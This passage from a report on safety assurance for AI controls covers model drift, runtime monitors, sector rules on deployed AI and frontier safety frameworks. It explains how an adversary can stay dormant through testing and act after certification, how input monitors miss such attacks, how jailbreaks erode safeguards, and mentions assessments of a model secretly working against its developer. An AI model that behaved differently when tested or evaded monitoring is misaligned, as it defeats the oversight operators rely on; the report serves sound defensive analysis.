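A supplier can also replace the model without any change to the customer's own code. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) lists model updates among the causes of shifting behaviour in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Suppose the depot's planner runs on a model that the supplier hosts, and a new version sends petrol to a nearly full tank once in four years instead of once in eight. Fatal fires then happen about once in 57,000 years instead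 of once in 114,000, and the shut-off needs a PFD of 0.004 instead of 0.008. The depot would find it hard to learn this from experience, because even with the new version there is more than a one in three chance that four years would pass without such an error.

The site can cause drift itself by changing a prompt, a tool or a threshold. Suppose the camera model gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and closes the valve above 0.5. After several needless closures, a supervisor raises the threshold to 0.8, and the model now misses ten spills in a hundred instead of two. A new tool can matter even more. If the depot gives its delivery planner permission to reset the shut-off, the planner becomes part of the safety system. Neither change alters the model, so a site that tracks only model versions would not record either one.

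Unlike corrosion, attackers adapt to a control. Marín and Chaudhary describe attackers who learn where an agent's limits are and then stay just within them. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests in a test, its PFD is 0.01 against people who each try once at random. But someone who finds a request that gets through can repeat it, and for that person the PFD is close to 1 until somebody changes the filter. Success may also attract more attempts, which would increase the demand on the control as it weakens.

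Finally, a person may approve each of the AI's decisions. Reviewers who almost never see a mistake can start approving by habit, and the approval log will hardly show it. Suppose the planner chooses the wrong tank once in a thousand deliveries. A careful reviewer who catches nine errors in ten approves 99.91 per cent of the choices. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention and catches only half of the errors approves 99.95 per cent, but lets through five times as many errors.

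Even alert reviewers can do harm. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. An analyst who credits human review with a tenfold risk reduction therefore needs to know how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overrule.

### Testing the old assumptions

The proof-test model assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that controls fail independently, that a repair makes the equipment as good as new, and that the test resembles a real demand. The ordinary shut-off that guards the AI planner meets these assumptions about as well as it did before the depot bought the planner, but the camera model meets few of them.

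| Assumption | AI inside the safety function | Conventional function guarding AI | AI used only in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | For the hardware only | Yes, but the demand rate may change | For the hardware; mistakes in the program are there from the start |
| Independent failures | Doubtful if controls share data or sensors | Yes, if the AI cannot reach the guard or corrupt its sensor | Doubtful if one AI tool wrote both the program and its tests |
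| As new after repair | No, because retraining produces a different model | Yes, with the usual reservations about ageing | Yes, until somebody regenerates the program |
| Representative tests | Only while the test data match the site | Yes, if flow rates and similar conditions stay the same | As for any other software |

The camera and its processor still fail at random, and the depot can treat them like any other electronics. Unless someone changes the trained model, it usually gives the same output for the same input, so its chance of missing a spill depends on the share of spills that look like images it gets wrong. That chance is above zero even on the day after a test. It then stays level until something changes, when it may jump, so the graph of the shut-off's PFD has steps instead of a sawtooth shape.

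A rough formula shows what testing can achieve here. Let *p* be the chance that the model misses a spill when it is working as approved, *d* the same chance after a harmful change, *r* the number of harmful changes per year, and *T* the test interval in years. If each test finds the change and somebody reverses it at once, and *rT* is small, then:

average PFD ≈ *p* + (*d* − *p*) × *rT*/2

If a camera model misses 2 per cent of spills when approved and 30 per cent after a harmful change, and one such change occurs every five years, yearly tests give an average PFD of about 0.048 and monthly tests about 0.022. No test interval can bring it below 0.02, so this model could never support a claim better than SIL 1. The formula also spreads the changes evenly over time, but many of them happen at identifiable times. A depot will learn more by testing after every update, every new camera and the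 first fog of autumn than by testing on the first of each month.

AI controls can lose their independence through a shared cause of failure that no wiring diagram shows. Two models trained on the same images are likely to misjudge the same fog, even if different companies built them. TR 5469 warns that comparing two AI systems generated from the same training data will probably fail to reveal what the data left out. It adds that an input crafted to mislead one model generally misleads models of a different design too. The beta factor used for duplicated shut-offs may be far above 10 per cent for two such models. Adding a float switch beside the camera would protect the depot better than adding a second camera model, because fog does not affect a float switch.

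A person who reviews the model's output is not fully independent of the model either, because a reviewer who sees "no spill" on the screen before looking at the image starts with an answer in mind. A depot that wants to credit the model and the reviewer as separate controls should have the reviewer judge the image before seeing the model's output.

Repair is harder to define for a trained model than for a valve. When the depot finds that its model misses spills in fog, the obvious remedy is to retrain it with foggy images. TR 5469 points out that data added to address one risk also affect how the model handles others, and that engineers cannot test each effect separately. The retrained model may detect spills better in fog but worse at dusk. The depot could instead restore the previous version, which would undo a bad update but would not correct for a change in the site. Either way, evidence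 collected for one version applies to another only to the extent that someone has checked that the two behave alike.

The easiest test to repeat is also the most misleading. Suppose the depot reruns the model every month on the 500 images it used for approval. An unchanged model will get the same score every time, however foggy the site has become. The test can detect a supplier's update or a corrupted file, but it has zero coverage for data drift and concept drift. It resembles the test at Buncefield, in which the technician lifted the lever before checking the alarm. To detect drift, the depot needs current images from the site, each reliably labelled by a person.

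AI used in development causes the fewest new problems in service. Once engineers have reviewed and tested the logic unit's program, the supplier can change the language model without affecting the running shut-off. But if an engineer uses a newer version of the model to rewrite part of the program two years later, the result is a new program that the old review does not cover.

### Evidence of decline

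Engineers can look up a valve's failure rate in databases covering many sites, but much less data is available for AI controls. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications and describes shifts in data as common in production. It also summarises an earlier review of AI in healthcare that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor performance. There is good evidence that drift happens, but this literature doesn't provide a general rate of decline that a hospital or depot could use in a PFD calculation.

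Part of the difficulty, as Naveed and colleagues note, is that operators of a deployed model often do not know the true outcome when it makes its prediction, so they watch for drift in the inputs or predictions instead. Some outcomes become known only later, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. With safety controls, acting on a warning can also remove the evidence of whether it was correct. If a hospital's model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and nurses treat the patient in time, the record shows a warning followed by no deterioration, just as it would after a false alarm. A study of decline would have to follow the same model at the same site over time, with outcomes established independently of its warnings.

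The most specific numbers for AI agents come from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (2026) modelled 847 workflows in which several language-model agents work together, and scored how stable their behaviour remained. The score fell below the chosen limit of 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. The decline sped up, from 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 to 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. By 500 interactions, drift had appeared in 53.2 per cent of the simulated financial analysis systems and 31.8 per cent of the office automation systems.

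If real agents behaved like this, a constant failure rate would be a poor assumption, since the decline speeds up. But the figures are projections, and the way the simulation was built may explain the acceleration. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the study as observed data, including its 42 per cent fall in task success, to support their claim that unadapted agents cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. Their other evidence is a two-week laboratory experiment in which researchers attacked live agents. It produced eleven case studies of failure, including one in which agents disclosed 124 email records. The experiment shows that agents can fail badly under attack, but it didn't measure whether they got worse with use. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their own monitoring framework empirically.

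Buncefield involved no AI, but it is instructive for human oversight. The supervisors' habit of freeing the stuck gauge shows that experienced people can get used to a warning sign on equipment they know is dangerous. An analyst should therefore not assume that a reviewer who performed well in the first month will still do so in the twentieth. Buncefield is one site without a comparison, so it cannot show how quickly attention fades or how common this is.

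### How a monitor detects a shift

Because true outcomes are scarce, engineers attach *runtime monitors*, programs that watch a model while it works and raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them into three kinds and try them on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. At the depot they would work like this:

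- An operating-domain monitor checks whether conditions are those the system was designed for, such as a minimum visibility.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the camera's images resemble the training images.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model itself is going wrong, such as a detected spill that appears and disappears from one frame to the next.

*SafeML* is a method of the out-of-distribution kind. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use it in a simulated line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one and read speed-limit signs. The monitor takes these steps:

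1. It compares the values in a new image with those in the training images by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least average amount by which one set of values has to move to match the other. If three training images have brightness 40, 50 and 60 and three new ones have 55, 65 and 75, each value has to move by 15, so the distance is 15.
2. It draws many random samples from the data and counts how often chance alone gives a distance at least as large. The resulting share is the *p-value*. If 4 samples in 1,000 do so, the p-value is 0.004.
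3. If the p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.01, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar, and the vehicle stops trusting the sign reader and falls back on a simpler form of cruise control.

The monitor makes the comparison separately for red, green and blue. Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe the rule inconsistently, but their formula flags an image if any one of the three colours fails the test. The rule could therefore flag up to 3 per cent of normal images. If the depot's camera used it once a minute, it could produce about 43 false flags a day. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce false flags but slow the response.

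The statistical distance measures how unusual the inputs are, not how often the model is wrong. A new coat of paint on the tank might change every image without affecting the model's ability to spot a spill. The model may also fail on images that look familiar, for instance because it never properly learned a rare type of spill. Dario and colleagues therefore regard out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. It can miss concept drift altogether, because the inputs may not have changed.

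Suppose the share of flagged images rises from 5 to 15 per cent. If the model misses 20 per cent of spills in flagged images and 1 per cent in the others, its overall miss rate roughly doubles, from about 2 to about 4 per cent. If it misses 1 per cent in both groups, the overall rate stays at 1 per cent. The monitor gives the same reading in both cases, so someone has to check a sample of flagged images and count the errors to find out which case applies.

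A shift in inputs is still a useful reason to investigate, as a repeated fault is for a gauge. It appears early, and detecting it doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. The depot might have a person take over at the valve while somebody checks the flagged images. It should not raise the model's PFD by a fixed amount for each unit of measured shift, because the two have no fixed relationship. Nor should it treat a lack of alerts from the monitor as proof that the model works. The monitor usually shares the model's camera, so a frozen image could cause both to fail.

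Monitors need maintenance as well. Somebody has to update the reference images when the depot changes legitimately, and a careless update can make the monitor classify fog as normal before anyone has checked how the model performs in it. TR 5469 adds that a system which detects drift and then updates its model must be able to determine when an update is safe and whether it has failed.

### A test that an adversary can wait out

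All these tests and monitors look for changes that happen without regard to the test. An adversary can time a change to come after it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule this out, however clever its design, when four conditions hold:

1. The adversary can stay inactive throughout the assessment, so that everything the assessor sees has the same probabilities as for an unattacked system.
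2. The adversary can tell when the system has been certified.
3. The certificate is permanent, and nobody inspects the system afterwards.
4. The adversary keeps its access and can make failures more likely once it becomes active.

The argument is short. During the assessment, the attacked system and a clean one look exactly alike, so any test that passes the clean one must pass the attacked one equally often. After that the adversary is free to act. If *H* is the number of uninspected tasks that the certificate permits, *v* the chance of failure per task under attack, *c* the chance of failure without it, and *g* the chance that a clean system earns its certificate, an adversary can cause on average at least

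*H* × (*v* − *c*) × *g*

extra failures. Suppose a certificate permits 1,000 tasks, the failure rate is 1 per cent normally and 20 per cent under attack, and clean systems pass 95 per cent of the time. The adversary can then expect to cause about 180 extra failures. A longer test does not reduce this number unless it also makes clean systems fail more often. An assessor could avoid the problem by certifying nothing, but then no good system would ever operate.

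More testing supports a stronger claim about the test period, but it can require far more trials than an assessment includes. In one of Singh's examples, where the counted event has a baseline rate of 45 per cent, ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 22,900 trials, and the assessment had 40. Even with that many trials, the claim would in effect stop applying on the day of certification.

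Singh also ran experiments, all in simulated or benchmark settings. In a simulation of robots working together, an adversary that switched on after certification made the planned distance between robots fall to or below a set threshold in 34 of 36 episodes. This distance is based on commanded positions, not collisions, and it breached the threshold fairly often even without an attack. In a randomised comparison on a banking benchmark, the attack added 1.98 security violations for every four tasks (95 per cent interval 1.67 to 2.29). These results show that such an adversary is feasible against the tested systems, but give little indication of how often anyone will attempt an attack. The theorem matters little in practice for a site with no capable adversary.

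The third condition is the easiest for an operator to remove. Singh shows that if somebody keeps watching after certification and can permanently revoke the certificate, a suitable statistical monitor limits excess failures to roughly the square root of the number of tasks. A hundred times as many tasks would then allow about ten times as many excess failures, instead of a hundred times as many. In an experiment against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score, such monitoring cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. The system also completed fewer tasks, because revoking a certificate stops good work too.

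This monitoring depends on counting failures correctly, and Singh assumes that the outcome records are trustworthy. A monitor that only measures the distance between images would not supply such records. An adversary that leaves the inputs looking ordinary would pass SafeML's check and still raise the failure rate.

A conventional guard changes what an attacker can achieve. An attacker who takes control of the depot's AI planner cannot make the float switch less reliable, provided the planner has no access to it, but can make the switch act much more often. If the planner sent fifty deliveries a year to a nearly full tank, a fatal fire would be expected about once in 290 years, even with the alarm and shut-off both performing as specified. To withstand this indefinitely, the depot would need a shut-off with a PFD of 0.00002, which is SIL 4. A much cheaper defence is available because an operator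 would answer the alarm and end the transfer in nine in ten of those deliveries. If the operator also stops using the planner after the first unexplained alarm, the attacker gets one or two attempts instead of fifty.

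## What sector rules require when deployed AI changes

The depot's operator can choose to stop using a planner after one unexplained alarm, but whether anyone is required to stop using a weakened AI system depends on the industry and the country. Road vehicles, medical devices and banking all have rules or standards for monitoring AI after approval, but these differ considerably on what must happen when the results are bad.

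A hypothetical hospital uses a model that checks brain scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its maker measured a *sensitivity* of 95 per cent, meaning it flags 95 of every 100 scans that show a bleed. The hospital then replaces its scanners. The new images are smoother, and sensitivity falls to 85 per cent although the software is the same. If ten scans a week show a bleed, the model now misses three a fortnight instead of one. The radiologist still finds the missed bleeds, but later.

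Because a radiologist eventually reads every scan, the hospital can measure the model's error rate, which many users of AI cannot do. Suppose the hospital compares the model's flags with the radiologists' findings after every 40 bleeds, or about every four weeks, and investigates if the model missed five or more. An unimpaired model would fail this check about 5 per cent of the time, so the hospital would investigate needlessly about once every year and a half. After the scanner change, the chance of catching the decline is 74 per cent on the first check and 93 per cent within two checks.

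### Medical devices in the United States

American law treats the model as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, and software that prioritises scans for a radiologist normally falls in the middle class. The maker usually has to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale.

The maker has to apply again if it later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a model the maker expects to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the agency's guidance for AI, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then release a change without a new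 application if the change follows the plan and passes the tests.

Under such a plan, the maker might have committed to retraining the model on images from new scanners and releasing the result only if sensitivity reached 93 per cent. The hospital could then get a corrected version within weeks. But the plan only permits the maker to change the model, without requiring it to find out whether a customer has bought new scanners. The old version stays cleared even with sensitivity at 85 per cent.

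Hospitals and device manufacturers must report incidents, but a hospital need not report a malfunction that has hurt nobody. When a hospital learns that a device may have contributed to a death, it has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. It has the same time to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. If a radiologist finds a bleed an hour late and the patient recovers badly, the staff may well blame the bleed rather than the device, in which case nobody files a report.

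The FDA can order a maker to stop distributing a device, and to tell hospitals to stop using it, if it has evidence of a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. In September 2025 the agency requested public comments on how developers and hospitals detect falling performance and what prompts them to look more closely, but the request created no duties.

### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

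The EU's AI Act is closer to functional safety. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 9 requires the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market, to identify the risks, adopt controls and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set beforehand. The Act gives no tolerable frequency of harm, so the provider proposes what risk is acceptable as well as how much risk reduction to credit to its controls.

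Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life and check that it still complies. The results go back into the risk assessment. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

The hospital, which the Act calls a *deployer*, has its own duties under Article 26. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the earliest duty in the example, because the hospital chose the scanners and would have to ask whether the model suits their images before scanning the first patient. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents an unacceptable risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider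 and the authorities.

However, a new scanner probably wouldn't require a fresh assessment of the model, because the AI system itself is unchanged. A fresh assessment is required only after a *substantial modification*, an unforeseen change to the system that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned in the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as under an FDA plan.

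These duties do not yet bind the hospital. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the application dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of most of the Act's direct requirements, so the duties planned for 2028 may never apply to the hospital in this form.

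Meanwhile, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents and any statistically significant rise in less serious ones that could change the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer must specify the statistical method in advance. A threshold of five misses in 40 bleeds could serve as that method if the hospital sends the manufacturer its results.

### Automated vehicles

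UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products. It requires the developer to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a given use in a given environment. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that check whether the claims in the safety case still hold (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The developer has to act when an indicator is violated.

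*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) presents an example safety argument for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The supporting claims are that the truck detects that it has left them and then manoeuvres to a safe condition, such as a stop at the roadside. Suppose the developer assumed that a truck would meet unexpected fog on one trip in a thousand, but the fleet's records show four in a thousand. The assumption is false even if every truck has stopped safely, and the developer has to revise the argument or keep the trucks off the road on foggy days.

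An indicator of this kind reveals a rise in risk much sooner than a count of deaths does. Human drivers in America cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet that drives ten million miles a year became three times as dangerous as human drivers, it would cause 0.3 deaths a year on average, and there would be a 74 per cent chance of a year with none.

The developer still decides what the indicators protect. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), "safe" in UL 4600 means that the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable as defined in the safety case, and whoever writes the safety case chooses that definition. Ratiu and colleagues add that published indicators often come without an explanation of how they contribute to safety. They propose further measurements, called meta-indicators, to check that the indicators perform as expected. For instance,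 a developer that counts late responses to fog would also need to know how often its trucks fail to log fog at all.

Governments have preferred to write their own rules. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They include Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 treaty. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

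A manufacturer will have to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, a standard Autonomous Vehicle International describes as driving at least as well as a competent human. The evidence is a safety case and an audited *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding and handling hazards. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The EU's approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, already provide for manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the authorities.

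The drafters have settled the reporting rules more firmly than what should happen after a report. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing the word "expected" from the explanation of reportable occurrences, to avoid implying an obligation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules. A list of discussion topics from May still included "system updates and thresholds" and how in-service monitoring would work in practice (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

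Vehicle approval has long included a continuing check that later vehicles match the approved type. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that an authority must be satisfied with the manufacturer's arrangements for ensuring this before it grants approval. This works well for brakes, but driving software can match the approved version exactly in every car and still perform worse as the streets around it change. If the manufacturer modifies the approved type, it must notify the authority, which decides whether the approval can be extended. The authority can also withdraw the approval, and other countries may ban the sale and use of vehicles that do not conform.

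In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is no approval to reopen. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* observes that the main evidence therefore comes after sale, from reports that the regulator, NHTSA, searches for problems. NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect. It has asked for comments on the draft global rules, including whether they conflict with American standards and how they would affect innovation.

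### Bank models

American banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. On 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). How rigorously a bank should test a model now depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines its purpose with the amount of business that relies on it. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The guidance uses "inherent risk" to refer to a model's complexity, assumptions and data quality, which differs from the term's meaning at a fuel depot.

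A bank should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and watch for changes in the bank's customers, products and markets. If the model's performance persistently falls outside thresholds the bank has set itself, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". In an urgent case, the bank may use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

None of this guidance is enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a checklist for bank examiners issued six months earlier, was firmer, covering targets for a model's accuracy and "required actions if model performance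 deteriorates".

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, on the ground that both are novel and changing rapidly. It therefore covers a credit-scoring formula that has barely changed in ten years but not an agent whose supplier may replace the underlying model next week. Their novelty is a better reason for provisional rules than for none. For now, each bank must decide for itself how to govern generative AI and agents. The OCC has announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, but *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that bankers have to sort out the risks of agents alone in the meantime.

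Even when the federal guidance covers a model, a bank can monitor the wrong measure. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes models that each pass their own checks while their combined results are unacceptable. Suppose a model scores creditworthiness out of 100, approves anyone above 60, and subtracts 5 points for uncertainty if the applicant has a long credit history and 15 if the history is short. Two applicants who both deserve 70 then score 65 and 55, and only the first gets the loan. The model still passes a check that applicants with equal scores are treated equally. If the bank starts advertising to younger people, who tend to have shorter credit histories, it will refuse more applicants who deserve a loan, even though the model hasn't changed. Under the federal guidance, banks should consider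 the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, but they again decide for themselves when to act.

### Duties to watch and duties to act

Srivastava points out in the R-BED framework that monitoring alone does not determine whether to restrict or stop a system. The five regimes differ more in the consequences they attach to monitoring results than in how much monitoring they require.

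| Regime | What sets the first requirement | What somebody watches | What reopens the decision | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Risk that the safety case defines as acceptable | Indicators tied to its claims | A violated indicator | The developer |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | No unreasonable risk | Performance on the road and reportable occurrences | A modified vehicle type, or the authority's own findings | The approval authority; other countries if vehicles do not conform |
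| FDA device rules | Device class and intended use | Complaints, injuries, deaths and malfunctions | A significant change outside the agreed plan, or evidence of serious danger | The maker, or the FDA by order |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties postponed) | Residual risk that the provider judges acceptable | Performance throughout the system's life | A substantial modification, or reason to doubt compliance | The provider, the deployer or a national authority |
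| US bank guidance (not enforceable) | Materiality | Outcomes against the bank's own thresholds | The bank's own policy | The bank; regulators if it breaks the law or acts unsafely |

For the hospital's scanners, the rules would take effect at very different times. The last two rows use rules from other industries for comparison.

| Rule | When somebody would have to notice | What it would compel |
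|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, input data | Before the new scanners come into use | The hospital checks that the images suit the model |
| EU AI Act, provider's monitoring | When the provider's plan picks up results from this hospital | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall if the model no longer complies |
| EU device law | When less serious incidents rise significantly | A report to the authorities |
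| US incident reporting | When staff connect a death or serious injury with the model | A report within ten working days |
| US change control plan | At no set time | Nothing, but the maker may release a corrected version |
| UL 4600, with an indicator of five misses in 40 | Probably within four to eight weeks | Action by whoever is responsible for the safety case |
| US bank guidance | At the next monitoring report | Nothing, though correction may be warranted |

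The hospital could therefore comply with every American rule in force and run the weakened model for years.

Regulators have reasons for not setting a numerical threshold in law. The Federal Reserve notes that a similar model can present different risks at two banks, so a practice that suits one may be wrong for the other. A scan reader can likewise present different risks in a trauma centre and a small clinic. In vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also contrasts the safety case with a single bright-line measure of performance. A single measure would have to cover both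 a robotaxi in a city and a truck on a motorway, and manufacturers would design their vehicles around it.

But a duty to monitor performance, with no limit that triggers action, leaves the approval in force however bad the results become. The hospital might find 85 per cent sensitivity this year and 80 per cent next year, and judge each figure tolerable because it is close to the last one. An agreed limit would also make the operator justify continued use once performance fell below it. Without one, a regulator or an injured patient has to show that the system is unsafe, mostly from data that the operator and the maker hold. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests that attaching indicators to safety claims would make official surveillance of products on the market more effective, but authorities would need to see the readings.

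*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, goes further than most of these rules. Under the framework, a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it, with revalidation at intervals or after particular events. A scanner replacement is an obvious candidate for such an event, and a hospital can recognise one without statistics.

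The regulators' reasons count against a uniform threshold, but they are much weaker against a threshold that each manufacturer proposes for its own product and a regulator approves. The FDA already accepts product-specific test criteria in change control plans. These criteria determine whether a new version may enter use, and the same plan could state the sensitivity below which the manufacturer must act on the version already in use. The EU's device law comes close to this because it requires manufacturers to choose their statistical method in advance, but the resulting duty is to report.

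The required action can be to fix the system while it stays in use. Suppose a flagged patient waits 10 minutes for a radiologist, an unflagged one waits 70, and everybody would wait 60 if the hospital had no model. At 95 per cent sensitivity, patients with bleeds wait 13 minutes on average. At 85 per cent they wait 19, which is worse than the hospital was promised but far better than 60, so an automatic shutdown would harm the patients it was meant to protect. A better rule would give the hospital and the maker a fixed number of days to correct the fault, and have radiologists look briefly at every unflagged scan in the meantime. If the hospital had instead used the model to decide which scans no radiologist needs to read, the same ten-point fall in sensitivity would leave an extra bleed undetected every week, and stopping at once would be right.

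## Safeguards as a condition for releasing frontier AI models

The hospital can count its model's mistakes because the model does only one job. A general model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes on almost any task people type in, so no single error rate describes it. The companies that build the most capable models, known as *frontier models*, have mostly written their own rules for when they may release one. Twelve companies published such rules, called frontier safety frameworks, after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

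### Capability thresholds

A framework sets out the safeguards a model must have once it gains a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and as "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

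OpenAI measures these abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so the capability level measures inherent risk. Staff then list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

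Like a safety integrity level (SIL), a capability level indicates how seriously engineers should take a hazard and makes permission depend on the controls. But a SIL 2 shut-off must fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred, while OpenAI sets no such figure for "High" and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. Two reviewers applying the framework could disagree about whether to approve a filter that stopped 99 of every 100 harmful requests in testing.

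The capability level is more like the consequence-only method for chemical plants, because better safeguards never lower it. But it can rise after release even if the model stays the same. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model and better tools to connect to it. The depot had the same problem when it raised its pumping rate.

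Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also relies more on argument than on numbers. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a developer whose model could help people with basic training make known biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan for its own models of this kind includes *classifiers* (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

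Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an example of such an argument. The argument addresses the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer, and consists of eight main claims with supporting ones. One is that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden and pervasive fault of this kind. Another is that, if it had, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This wording is probably as precise as the evidence allows, but an outsider could not tell from it whether the risk had doubled since the previous report.

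Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, and a governance body within the company must find the case adequate before general release.

### Safeguards that weaken after release

Safeguards against misuse weaken as users find and share *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. All four main documents address this possibility, but mostly in general terms.

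| Document | What sets the required safeguards | What follows if they weaken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Staff check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A capability or usage threshold | Staff keep testing and maintain protections at least as robust as before, without a guarantee |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level | Staff update the safety case and may update the safeguards |
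| EU code of practice, July 2025 | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | The developer updates its report, and restricts, withdraws or recalls the model if necessary |

OpenAI's clause applies when the company has "reasonable evidence" that safeguards are not working as expected. The clause does not restrict the model while the review is pending and sets no deadline for the review, whereas a minimum equipment list would limit the number of days allowed for a repair.

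Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for biological weapons but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the hundreds of outsiders who take part in its reward programmes. The comparison covered its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. By Anthropic's own assessment, the system met the company's goal of matching or beating the outsiders. A test that runs continuously and improves with the attackers is much closer to what such a safeguard needs than a yearly proof test.

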